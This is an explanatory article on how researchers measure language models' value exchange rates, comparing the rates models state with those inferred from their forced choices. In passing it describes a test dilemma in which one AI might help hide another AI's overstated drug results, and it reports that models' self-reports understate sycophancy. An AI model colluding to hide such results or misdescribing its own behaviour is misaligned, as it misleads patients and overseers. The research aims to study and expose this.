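# Stated and choice-revealed value exchange rates in language models

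## What is a value exchange rate, and in what two ways can a language model give one?

A value exchange rate is how much of one good a chooser treats as worth a given amount of another. Economists have long estimated these rates for people, who trade pay against safety and income against years of life. Researchers now also estimate them for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and answer written prompts.

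One way to get a model's exchange rate between money now and money later is to ask how many dollars in a year would be exactly as good as $1,000 today. If the model answers $1,100, its stated rate is 1.1 later dollars per present dollar. The other way is to have the model make a series of choices between $1,000 now and various larger amounts in a year, without asking which amount would be equally good. Suppose it nearly always takes the $1,000 when the later amount is $1,050, nearly always waits for $2,000, and picks each option about half the time when the later amount is around $1,500. Those choices imply a rate of about 1.5. These figures are invented, but researchers use both procedures, and the two need not give the same rate.

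Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the series of choices on a range of models. The models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from half to thirty times as large, delayed by one to sixty months, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers. For each delay, the curve gives an *indifference point*, the quantities at which a chooser picks the two options equally often. Carson and Louviere (2011), in *A Common Nomenclature for Stated Preference Elicitation Approaches*, class the outright question as a *matching question*, one that asks for the quantity that would make two options equally good.

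### The working definitions

A *forced choice* makes the model pick one of the listed options, without letting it abstain or call them equal. In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". An *expanded choice* also allows answers such as "equal" or "depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both formats, reasoning that a forced choice reduces strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty to a single outcome. Because a model must choose even when it has no settled preference, researchers can calculate a rate from enough of these answers whether or not it has one.

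*Utility* is a number that a researcher assigns to an outcome so that outcomes with higher numbers are the ones the model chooses more often. In the basic theory only the order of these numbers means anything. An exchange rate survives that, because it depends only on which quantities tie. Write U_A(N) for the utility of N units of good A and U_B(M) for the utility of M units of good B. The exchange rate at N is the M that solves

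U_B(M) = U_A(N),

and stretching the whole scale, in any way that keeps the order, leaves that M where it was. (Getting utilities out of a heap of As and Bs takes some statistics, which the next section works through.) The solution can change with N, though. Someone might want $1,500 next year in place of $1,000 today and settle for much less than $1.5 million in place of a million, so a rate belongs to the amounts at which somebody measured it.

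The "goods" can be abstract. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied two kinds of medical error, the missed illness and the false alarm. If a model must answer yes or no and diagnoses illness whenever it puts the probability above one in six, it acts as though one missed illness is as bad as five false alarms. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of written life stories in which household income and age at death varied at random. They estimated how strongly each feature affected the choice (its *attribute weight*) and divided the weight on longevity by the weight on income. That ratio is also an exchange rate, because it gives the income that makes up for a shorter life.

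Some studies only rank values. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked sixteen values, including privacy and creativity, by how often each one won out in a model's choices. A ranking can place privacy above creativity, but it doesn't show how much creativity would make up for a breach of privacy. Rankings are weaker evidence about exchange rates than ratios of costs or weights, but they are much more common.

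A *stated rate* is the exchange rate a model gives when asked directly, either as a rate or as weights that imply one. A *choice-revealed rate* is the exchange rate a researcher infers from the model's choices between options, which are usually hypothetical. In the opening example, the stated rate was 1.1 and the choice-revealed rate was 1.5.

With both methods, it can be unclear whose trade-offs the rate describes. Mazeika and colleagues asked what the model itself would prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can recover human preferences, so they had GPT-5.4 choose as an American adult might, and their result is closer to an estimate of other people's trade-offs. A fair comparison of stated and choice-revealed rates has to give the model the same role in both.

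### Repeated questions and fresh contexts

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and, at the usual settings, draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get an "A" on one run and a "B" on the next, so researchers estimate the probability of each choice by asking many times. The number a model gives in reply to a matching question can also vary from run to run, so a gap between two rates means little unless we know how much each rate varies by itself.

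Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories twice, at the default randomness setting. Its two sets of choices correlated at 0.83 when it answered immediately and at 0.88 when it reasoned first. For people who saw a pair again four weeks later, the correlation was 0.49, which means they picked the same life about 74 percent of the time. By this measure, the model's choices were much more consistent than people's.

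Which story came first should not matter, but it also shifted GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as much as it shifted people's, and in the opposite direction. Averaging over repeats does not reduce this kind of bias if the order stays the same, so Mazeika and colleagues put each pair to the model in both orders and pooled the counts.

Researchers can ask a model every question as though it were the first, which they cannot do with a person. A model has access only to the text in its current *context*, the prompt and conversation so far, so if each question goes into a fresh context, the model has no access to its earlier answers. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, insist on a fresh context for each question when working through a chat window, because within one session a model tends to keep its later choices consistent with a principle it has already endorsed. Abdel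 Haq and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5.4 each pair of stories separately, while their human respondents went through six pairs in a row. Carson and Louviere note that human respondents may learn about their own preferences over a sequence of questions, or start to answer strategically.

Measuring each rate in a fresh context makes agreement between the two more informative, because the model cannot have copied one from the other. It also makes the test harder than ordinary use, where a user may ask an assistant for its priorities and then give it the decision in the same conversation, while the first answer is still in the context.

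### What "stated" and "revealed" mean, and to whom

This literature uses the labels "stated" and "revealed" differently from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to infer consumers' preferences from what they buy, and economists still use "revealed" only for actual behavior, not for choices on a questionnaire. In an example from Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis*, commuters' answers to "do you prefer to walk or take the subway to work?" are stated preference data. Revealed preference data would come from observing how they travel.

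Carson and Louviere define a stated preference survey as any survey whose questions carry information about preferences. This includes both the matching question and the *discrete choice experiment*, in which respondents pick from a set of options whose features the researcher varies. In *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) likewise count both "just asking" and choices from hypothetical menus as stated preference methods, and they warn that the results of either may fail to predict what consumers do in a market. By this definition, nearly all the research on language models consists of stated preference studies.

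Many papers on language models distinguish stated from revealed preferences differently. Chiu and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which, for example, a monitoring AI finds that a scientific AI has been overstating the results of a drug that dying children depend on, and must either report this or help hide it. They call the choices in these dilemmas "revealed" because they are what models *actually* chose. Their "stated" preferences come from asking the model which of two named values is more important to uphold. Both methods use written forced-choice questions, and they differ in whether the values are named directly or presented through a story.

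*Utility Engineering* does not fit neatly into either of the two vocabularies. Mazeika and colleagues call their forced choices stated preferences because the prompt explicitly asks which outcome the model prefers, and Mahajan and colleagues classify the work the same way. But the paper also notes that a model may deny a preference when asked about it directly, even though its choices imply it. Describing that mismatch requires separate terms for the model's direct answers and its choices, and "stated" already covers both.

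Carson and Louviere concede that the two terms are "somewhat deceptive" even in their own field, because surveys and sales records alike supply only data from which one infers a preference. Their advice is to say what the researcher did. For language models that comes down to three levels:

- **Asked for.** The model names the rate, the weights or the order of its values in reply to a direct question.
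- **Inferred from hypothetical choices.** The model picks between described options, or decides written cases, and a researcher works back to the rate.
- **Shown in action.** The model does something with consequences inside its environment, and the rate comes from what it did.

Lydia Nottingham, who worked on *Mind the Gap*, lists three sources of what she calls revealed preferences: game-like environments in which a model acts as an agent, records of conversations with real users, and realistic written scenarios. In the scheme above, the agent environments count as action, as do the conversation records that show the model doing real work. The written scenarios count as hypothetical choices. The labels therefore correspond as follows.

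| Work | What the chooser was given | Label in the work | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and Louviere | People name the amount that leaves them indifferent | Stated | Asked for |
| Carson and Louviere | People pick from described options | Stated | Hypothetical choice |
| Mazeika and colleagues | A model picks one of two states of the world | Stated | Hypothetical choice |
| Chiu and colleagues | A model picks the more important of two named values | Stated | Asked for |
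| Chiu and colleagues | A model picks an action in a dilemma | Revealed | Hypothetical choice |
| Gu and colleagues | A model says yes or no to a general principle | Stated | Asked for |
| Gu and colleagues | A model picks A or B in a short scenario | Revealed | Hypothetical choice |
| Yamin and colleagues | A model reports the error costs it would use | Stated | Asked for |
| Yamin and colleagues | A model decides written medical cases | Revealed | Hypothetical choice |

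The following sections mainly compare the rates a model states when asked with the rates inferred from its hypothetical choices, because most of the evidence is about these two. They also include evidence from models' actions where it exists.

The papers that use the word "revealed" have a reasonable argument for it. A person's questionnaire answers differ from their purchases because only the purchases cost money. A language model receives both tests and real tasks as text, and a written case that asks for a diagnosis may look much like a clinic's request. The middle level also covers a wide range of designs. Mazeika and colleagues set two goods side by side and ask for a preference, which makes the trade-off explicit. Yamin and colleagues ask for a diagnosis and work out the costs of error afterwards. The second design is closer to conduct, but no patient is treated, so it seems wrong to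 give it the same name as a record of what a deployed system did.

### Why compare them

Asking a language model for a rate can take one question, whereas inferring a rate from its choices takes many choices and a statistical model. Abdel Haq and colleagues used 21,270 distinct pairings of life stories, and Chiu and colleagues used 3,000 dilemmas. Asking is also the only method open to most people who use these systems. A doctor who wants to know how a diagnostic assistant weighs a missed illness against a false alarm will ask it, and may rely on the reply. Yamin and colleagues consider a faithful answer critical for verifying how such decisions are made. Gu and colleagues add that when models carry out long tasks on their own, no human can check every intermediate decision, and the user may have to rely mostly on the principle the model states.

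*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives reason to doubt such replies. It compared models' descriptions of their own behavior with what they did, on matters such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Direct self-reports had a correlation of just 0.04 with behavior. Asking the model to compare two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still poor, and the self-reports tended to understate harmful behavior. The experiment measured how often a model does something, not how it trades one good against another, so it cannot settle whether models report their exchange rates accurately.

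A gap between the stated and choice-revealed rates would not by itself show that the choices are the better guide. Abdel Haq and colleagues make this point about people, who may not wear a seatbelt even though they believe life is priceless. The reason for doubt is different for a model. A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it is indifferent, and a user who trusted the resulting rate would be relying on an artifact of the question.

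## How is an exchange rate worked out from a model's forced choices?

A single forced choice, such as picking ten units of one good over five of another, shows only that the model values the ten more than the five. To estimate an exchange rate from many such choices, researchers either fit a curve to the utility of each good or, when the options differ in several features, compare the weights on those features.

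### Utilities from pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues take the first approach, with goods such as lives in different countries or the well-being of particular people. They combine each good with each of a set of amounts to make outcomes of the form "N units of X". The model chooses between the two outcomes in each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and they treat the share of answers that pick an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

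The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes in their main experiments, from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax, which make 124,750 pairs. They queried 8,965 of these, about 7 percent. They began with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice and made a first estimate of the utilities. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. Such pairs are more informative because, when a model always prefers one outcome, such as $500,000 over $10, its choices don't show how far apart the two utilities are.

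To turn the probabilities into utilities, they use a *Thurstonian* model. It treats the utility of an outcome as something that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². On each occasion the outcome with the higher utility wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6), or about 73 percent, so x should win 14 or 15 of the 20 answers. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

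The fitted utilities can then predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they correctly predicted the model's choice in 92.0 percent of such pairs, compared with 50.3 percent when the same procedure was run on random answers. GPT-4o's choices therefore follow an order, at least within this format. This doesn't show that a particular exchange rate is accurate, since many different rates can be compatible with nearly the same order.

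Every amount of every good gets its own mean and variance, so this step doesn't require ten units of a good to have a higher utility than five. The prompt also leaves the rest of the world unspecified. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to the observation that it has been.

### From two curves to a rate

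The next step ties the amounts of each good together. For every good, Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The number b is the utility of one unit, and a controls how fast utility rises with the amount. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If the curve misses the separately estimated utilities by too much (a mean squared error above 0.05), they drop the good and report no rate for it.

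The exchange rate comes from the amounts at which two curves reach the same height. Take two invented goods with

U_A(N) = ln N + 0.5 and U_B(M) = 0.8 ln M + 1.2.

Ten units of A have a utility of 2.80. To find the matching amount of B, set 0.8 ln M + 1.2 equal to 2.80, which gives ln M = 2.00 and M = 7.4. So 10 A are worth about 7.4 B. Repeat this for 100 A, whose utility is 5.11, and the answer is about 132 B. In general,

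M = e^((b_A − b_B)/a_B) × N^(a_A/a_B),

which for these two goods is 0.42 × N^1.25.

A unit of A is thus worth 0.42 B when there is only one, 0.74 B when there are ten and 1.32 B when there are a hundred. A becomes worth more than B at about 33 units. If a model stated that one A is worth 0.74 B, its statement would match its choices at ten units but not at a hundred, and no other single number would do better across the whole range. To compare stated and choice-revealed rates fairly, researchers have to ask for the stated rate at the same amounts used in the choices.

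When the two slopes are equal, the exponent is 1 and the rate is the same at every amount. If both slopes were 1 in the example, one A would be worth about half a B whether there were ten or ten thousand.

Unequal slopes also make the rate depend on which good the comparison starts from. Starting from 10 A gave 0.74 B per A, but starting from 10 B gives a match at 12.7 A, or 0.79 B per A. Mazeika and colleagues say they combine "forward and backward comparisons" and treat the resulting rates as reciprocal, so that they can express every good in terms of one reference good. They don't give a formula for the combination. None is needed if the slopes are equal, but otherwise the published rate depends on which amounts they used and how they averaged.

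They do specify the average for a different step, pooling rates across models or goods, where they use the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product). This is a sensible choice for rates. If one model values an A at 2 B and another values it at half a B, the ordinary average is 1.25 B per A. With the rates inverted, the ordinary average is also 1.25 A per B, so each good would be worth more than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

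### Prices from a ratio of weights

The second approach needs no curve for each good. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used it to estimate what language models would pay for the features of a hotel room, without asking them for a price. They took the rooms from a study of human guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), set in a Hong Kong hotel. A room could have a harbour or city view, for example, and come with or without access to the hotel's club. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. This gave 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. The prompt described the model as an assistant to a user who relies on it for all decisions, so any price implied by its choices is one it would pay on the user's behalf.

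They fitted a *logit model*, in which the utility of a room is a weighted sum of its features:

U = β_view × view + β_club × club + … + β_price × price.

The probability of choosing room A over room B is e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B)). Like the Thurstonian formula, this depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding club access raises the utility by β_club, and adding p dollars to the bill changes it by β_price × p, which is a loss because β_price is negative. The two cancel out when

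p = −β_club / β_price,

and that p is the implied price of club access. (The formula in the paper leaves out the minus sign, though the reported prices have the sign this version gives.)

GPT-4o's fitted weights were 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price. Reusens and colleagues had put the features on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. The standard deviation is 0.5 for club access, which half the rooms have, and about HK$566 for price. Dividing each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 7.44 for club access and −0.0055 for each extra dollar, and the ratio is about HK$1,349.

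A single weight means little on its own, because in a logit model all the weights grow when choices become more predictable. Dividing one weight by another removes that common factor. On the same scale, the price weight was −1.17 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and −13.25 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a preview version from February 2026. This doesn't mean that money mattered eleven times as much in Gemini's choices, since those choices were also the most predictable of the three models'.

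The researchers then swapped the two rooms in every pair and repeated the whole exercise. The implied prices for two of the features, in Hong Kong dollars, were:

| Feature | Order of rooms | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | Original | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Club access | Swapped | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 |
| Harbour view | Original | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Harbour view | Swapped | 193 | 365 | 241 |

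All three models valued club access above the view in both room orders, whereas the human guests had valued the view more, at HK$771 compared with HK$437 for the club. The models' ranking is much steadier than their prices. GPT-4o's price for a harbour view tripled when only the order of the rooms changed.

A logit model can account for some of this order effect by including a constant for the second position. The same arithmetic then converts that constant into a money value for being listed first. In the original order, this value is about HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than its choices imply for the view, and about HK$100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

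Reusens and colleagues also reworded the room descriptions in three ways and re-estimated the prices in both orders. Gemini's prices stayed fairly close together, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied the most, with some falling below zero. Prices also depended heavily on how much detail a description included. Cutting the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the club description lowered the implied price by about half in all three models. Adding famous people's boats and a sunset to the harbour view roughly doubled its price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. The researchers attribute these changes to positive framing, which may explain most of them. But a club known to serve breakfast is arguably a better club, so some of the change could be a reasonable response to new information.

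This formula always gives one rate, unlike the curves in the previous approach, because it assumes that each extra dollar counts the same at HK$1,600 as at HK$3,200 and that a view adds the same utility to a cheap room as to an expensive one. Reusens and colleagues therefore describe their prices as averages, not as the thresholds at which a model would switch rooms. A single price per feature is easier to compare with a stated price, but the researcher gets it only by assuming away the variation that the A and B example shows.

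### When the choices give no rate

The method fails most clearly when a model ignores the content of the options and chooses by their order. Llama 3.2 3B, one of several small models that Reusens and colleagues tested and excluded, always chose the first room. No room feature affected its choices, so there were no weights to divide to get an exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, so a model that answers "A" each time gets a 50–50 split, just as a truly indifferent model would. They argue that such a split usually does reflect indifference. When the options were $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it took the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Across many models, utilities fitted to the pooled answers also predicted new choices better than utilities fitted without pooling. The car example is persuasive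 because changing the sum did change the answer. However, these three sums only place the car's value somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, so the indifference point is imprecise. If a model kept answering "A" at every sum, there would be no reason to read its 50–50 split as a tie in value.

A rate can also be missing because one feature decides every choice. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, it took the cheapest room every time. When two rooms differed by HK$400, the smallest gap in the design, this choice implies that the model valued the more expensive room's extras at less than HK$400, but not how much less. The fitting procedure also breaks down, because making the price weight more negative always improves the fit. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o took the cheaper room in more than 95 percent of pairs, which left just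 enough exceptions for the software to return estimates. Llama's estimates included a price of minus HK$190 for club access, which implies that the user would pay to avoid it, and the underlying weight was statistically significant.

The opposite problem arises when a model barely responds to the amount. Reusens and colleagues had the models choose hotel rooms for a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. Gemini's implied price for club access rose to HK$92,562, even though no two rooms differed by more than HK$1,600. Dividing by a price weight close to zero produces an enormous number. Gemini's behavior was sensible given the instructions, and "price hardly mattered" would describe it better than any dollar figure. When the researchers added three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini's price weight turned positive, and they reported no implied prices.

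A flat curve causes the same problem in the first approach. If a_B is 0.05, a utility difference of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, in the amount of B. The rule for dropping badly fitted goods does not help, because a flat line can fit flat utilities very well. And if the experiment offered no more than 100 B, the claim that 100 A equal 132 B would be an extrapolation beyond the amounts the model chose between.

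Both groups leave out cases that fail their checks. Mazeika and colleagues also exclude models whose choices between money now and money later don't form a consistent curve. This avoids reporting meaningless rates, but it means the published rates cover only the models and goods that passed the checks.

### Why the uncertainty can be wide

Dividing one estimate by another can magnify the error in both. Suppose the weight on a feature is exactly 1, and the estimated loss of utility per $100 is 0.5, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The implied price of the feature is $200, but the ends of the interval give prices of $111 and $1,000, so the uncertainty extends much further above the estimate than below it. If the interval included zero, the price would have no upper limit.

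A common way to report the uncertainty in the ratio is to draw new samples from the recorded choices, recalculate the ratio each time, and give the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. Reusens and colleagues don't give such a range for each price, but they do report whether each weight differs significantly from zero and how much prices vary across rewordings, a fresh set of 240 pairs, and ten repeats at a more random setting. In the run that produced GPT-4o's price of HK$116 for a harbour view, the weight on the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the tripling after the swap may be partly ordinary sampling error.

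When a rate is calculated from fitted curves, an error in utility affects it exponentially. A mistake of 0.2 in a good's utility multiplies the matching amount by about 1.3 when the slope is 0.8, and by more than 7 when the slope is 0.1. The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* are therefore only partly reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the wording and relabelled the options, and the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a correlation over hundreds of outcomes can remain high while one good shifts by 0.2 relative to another, and that shift may be enough to change a rate severalfold.

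Resampling the answers to one prompt also doesn't capture how much the results vary between equally reasonable wordings. For Llama 3.3 70B, this variation changed the sign of some exchange rates.

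## How is a model asked to state a rate, and how is the gap measured?

Researchers ask models for rates in several ways. Yamin and colleagues asked models what diagnostic errors should cost, both for an illness in general and for one patient. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini how heavily they weighted the features of goods such as condos. Mahajan and colleagues asked which of two values should come first. The table gives wording from these prompts and adds an invented matching question for comparison.

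| Way of asking | Sample wording | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Matching question | "How many B would be exactly as good as 10 A?" | One quantity |
| Ratio for a whole domain | "What do you think the relative costs should be for each of these errors?" | A cost for each error |
| Ratio for one case | "Given this patient's specific characteristics, what do you think the relative costs should be…" | A cost for each error |
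| Weights on a fixed scale | "Respond with how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions…" | Five numbers from −100 to 100 |
| Abstract ranking | "When these two values are in tension, which should generally take priority?" | One value, "equal" or "it depends" |

A matching question can leave any of its quantities blank for the respondent to fill in. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) gives examples with gambles. A person might state the sure sum that is worth as much as a 60 percent chance of 30, or the chance of winning 20 that is worth as much as that gamble. The answer is a rate in real units at known amounts, so it can be compared directly with an indifference point from choices.

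People find it hard to state a rate directly. Respondents in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* had trouble naming the number of patients that would balance two treatment programs, so the researchers narrowed it down through a series of choices. This method can't be used to compare a language model's stated rate with the rate its choices reveal, because both rates would then come from choices.

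Yamin and colleagues use two prompts to ask a model for costs on any scale it chooses, then divide one cost by another. The prompt for the whole domain tells the model to imagine it is helping to design a diagnostic support system. The prompt for a single case first describes the patient. The researchers treat the answers as self-reports of the costs the model uses, but both prompts ask what the costs *should* be. A model could answer that ethical question well and still use different costs when diagnosing, without having misdescribed itself. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how heavily the model believes it weighted each feature.

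Plunkett and colleagues' prompt shows the model two options, such as a pair of central vacuum systems for Jason Bourne, and tells it to report its weights without stating its decision. The model therefore considers a specific choice but has no stated decision from which to infer its weights. When the researchers estimate weights from choices, they divide each difference between the options by the feature's range, so a weight on suction power refers to the full difference between the weakest and strongest systems. The prompt for reported weights doesn't mention a range, so the ratio of two reported weights can be converted to a rate in decibels per air watt only if those weights assume the same ranges.

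To rank sixteen values, Mahajan and colleagues asked each model 1,200 questions, covering every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings. The resulting ranking gives only the order of the values, not how much more a model values one than another.

### Refusals, ties and answers without a number

A model asked to trade lives against money may refuse, call the options equal, or answer that such things cannot be quantified. Calling them equal can be a real answer. For example, if a model answers that treating 100 children is worth as much as treating 100 adults, its stated rate at those amounts is 1.

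Respondents may also answer "equal" to avoid the choice. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol* (Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) plans an Australian survey on this trade-off and lists other reasons for choosing "equal": the choice is unpleasant, it is too difficult, the person has misunderstood it, or the answer ends the survey sooner. The protocol checks the answer by then asking about 100 patients against 75. Anyone who counts every patient alike should now prefer the 100. The same check works on a model. If the model still answers "equal", the researcher should record a refusal to compare rather than a rate of 1, because the model hasn't expressed the preference that a rate of 1 implies.

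Some respondents always favor the same group, however few patients it contains. Peasgood and colleagues note that these respondents have no trade-off ratio, and that researchers have variously reported them separately, dropped them, or assigned them a value just beyond the last one offered. *Who should receive treatment?* reports that only 42.0 to 50.8 percent of respondents were willing to trade across its four scenarios, so its median indifference points describe about half the sample at most. A median rate for a language model should likewise be reported with the share of usable answers.

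When the reply contains no number, the researcher can press for one and still record the model's reluctance. Yamin and colleagues do this for diagnoses. Their prompt asks for one line on whether the model can make a decision and another on what it would decide if it had to. A matching question could likewise ask whether the model can give a number and what number it would give if it had to. The second answer may be poorly grounded, but so may a forced choice, and the comparison is fairer if both methods put the same pressure on the model to answer.

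Plunkett and colleagues drop replies that leave out a feature or make one up, which is reasonable for a formatting failure. Dropping refusals is riskier because they probably cluster on particular goods, so the remaining average would cover only the comparisons the model readily answers. Mahajan and colleagues leave "equal" and "depends" out of their rankings but report how often each model gives them. Whether a study allows these answers can change the measured gap a great deal.

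### Both directions, and more than once

If a model states that 10 A are worth 7 B, a researcher can ask it in a fresh context how many A are worth 7 B. A consistent model would answer 10. If it answers 14, the first answer values an A at 0.7 B and the second at 0.5 B, so the stated rates differ by a factor of 1.4 even before they are compared with the model's choices. The geometric mean, 0.59 B, is a fair summary of the two.

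The return question has to use the amount given in the first answer. Asking how many A are worth *10* B would test something else, because a rate can legitimately change with the amounts, as it did for the two invented goods in the previous section.

The direction in which group sizes are adjusted also affects how extreme an answer can get. Peasgood and colleagues start with 100 patients on each side and shrink the group that the respondent prefers, which cannot fall below one patient. Enlarging the other group instead would put no upper limit on the answer. A model free to give any number can reply "a billion", and one such reply will dominate an arithmetic mean.

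The prompt can also suggest an answer. Peasgood and colleagues acknowledge that starting from equal groups biases their results towards equality. Yamin and colleagues leave a blank placeholder where the costs go, so the model has no sample number to copy. However, they always list the false alarm before the missed illness, and reversing the order would show whether that matters.

Repeating a prompt in a fresh context doesn't always add information. Plunkett and colleagues set the sampling randomness to zero, so an identical prompt should get nearly the same reply each time. They instead vary the prompt and average ten reports for each character. Mahajan and colleagues also remove the randomness, and argue that their rankings therefore reflect genuine propensities of the models. That claim is too strong, because removing randomness doesn't remove the influence of the prompt's wording. Their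 use of five templates is a more useful precaution because it varies that wording.

### Four measures of the gap

The most direct measure is the ratio of the two rates. Suppose a model states that one missed illness is as bad as ten false alarms, while its diagnoses imply two. The rates differ by a factor of 5. In percentages, the stated rate is 400 percent above the implied one, yet the implied rate is only 80 percent below the stated one. *Analyzing lognormal data* recommends avoiding percentages for ratios because of this asymmetry. A logarithm removes it:

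log₂(10 / 2) = 2.32, and log₂(2 / 10) = −2.32.

On this scale, zero means agreement and each whole unit means a doubling. Yamin and colleagues use it to measure how far a model's implied costs are from the costs it was prompted to adopt. A summary of many rates has to average the absolute values, because otherwise a fourfold overstatement and a fourfold understatement would cancel out and look like perfect agreement. The measure also requires both rates to be positive, so it can't be used when a model's choices imply that it would give something up to avoid a benefit.

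The *correlation of weights* tells whether features with higher weights in a model's choices also get higher weights in its reports. Plunkett and colleagues use it, pooling five features from each of 100 kinds of decision. It is insensitive to scale, and that makes it a poor guide to exchange rates. Suppose the weights behind a model's choices are 80, 50 and 20, so that the first feature counts four times as much as the third. Here are three possible reports:

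| Reported weights | Correlation with 80, 50, 20 | Rank correlation | Rate between first and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 40, 25, 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 48, 52, 12 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 4 |

The report of 60, 50, 40 correlates perfectly but gets the rate wrong by a factor of 2.7. Halving every weight leaves the rate unchanged, because the factor cancels in the ratio. Squeezing the weights towards the middle changes the rate, but neither change affects the correlation. The report in the last row has the lowest correlation and puts the first two features in the wrong order, but it gets this particular rate exactly right.

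Weights that can be negative make the problem worse. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to use weights drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. If a model reported +100 for every positive weight and −100 for every negative one, its reports would correlate with those weights at about 0.87, even though they contained no information about the weights' sizes.

The *match rate* is how often the model makes the decision with the lowest expected cost. Yamin and colleagues work out that decision from a set of costs and the model's own estimate of the probability that a patient is ill, which they get from a separate prompt. If one missed illness is as bad as c false alarms, and deferring is not an option, diagnosing illness has the lower expected cost when the probability is above 1/(c + 1). That threshold is 9 percent for the stated rate of 10 and 33 percent for the implied rate of 2.

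Only patients whose chance of illness is between 9 and 33 percent can reveal the difference between the stated and implied rates. If a fifth of the patients fall in that range and the model always acts on its implied rate, the stated rate matches 80 percent of the decisions. If none do, it matches all of them, even though it is five times the implied rate. Conversely, a stated rate of 2.2 is nearly right, but it would match no decisions if every patient had a 32 percent chance of illness. The match rate therefore depends on the patients as well as the costs. It also favors the choice-revealed costs if the researcher scores them on the decisions used to estimate them, because the stated costs were not fitted to those decisions.

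When a study has only two orderings, the remaining option is a *rank correlation*. Mahajan and colleagues rank the sixteen values once by how often each wins the abstract comparisons, and again by Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that rises with each win, in the dilemmas. With n values, and d for the difference between a value's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of sixteen values lowers Spearman's rank correlation from 1 to 0.997, whereas the same swap in a ranking of three lowers it to 0.5. The correlation doesn't depend on whether the swapped values were nearly tied or far apart.

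### The ceiling set by noise

Even a model that described its weights perfectly would not get a correlation of 1, because both sets of weights contain error. The *reliability* of a method is the share of the variation in its results that would persist if someone ran it again. A researcher can estimate it by running the method twice, independently, and correlating the results. If the errors in the two methods are unrelated, they add to the spread of each set of weights without adding to what the sets have in common, which gives

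observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of choice-revealed weights).

With a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.48, or about 0.62. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge would score only 0.69, so a reader who took 0.62 as the true correlation would badly underestimate the model's self-knowledge. If 0.6 is the reliability of a single run, averaging ten independent runs would raise it to about 0.94 and the observed correlation to 0.78.

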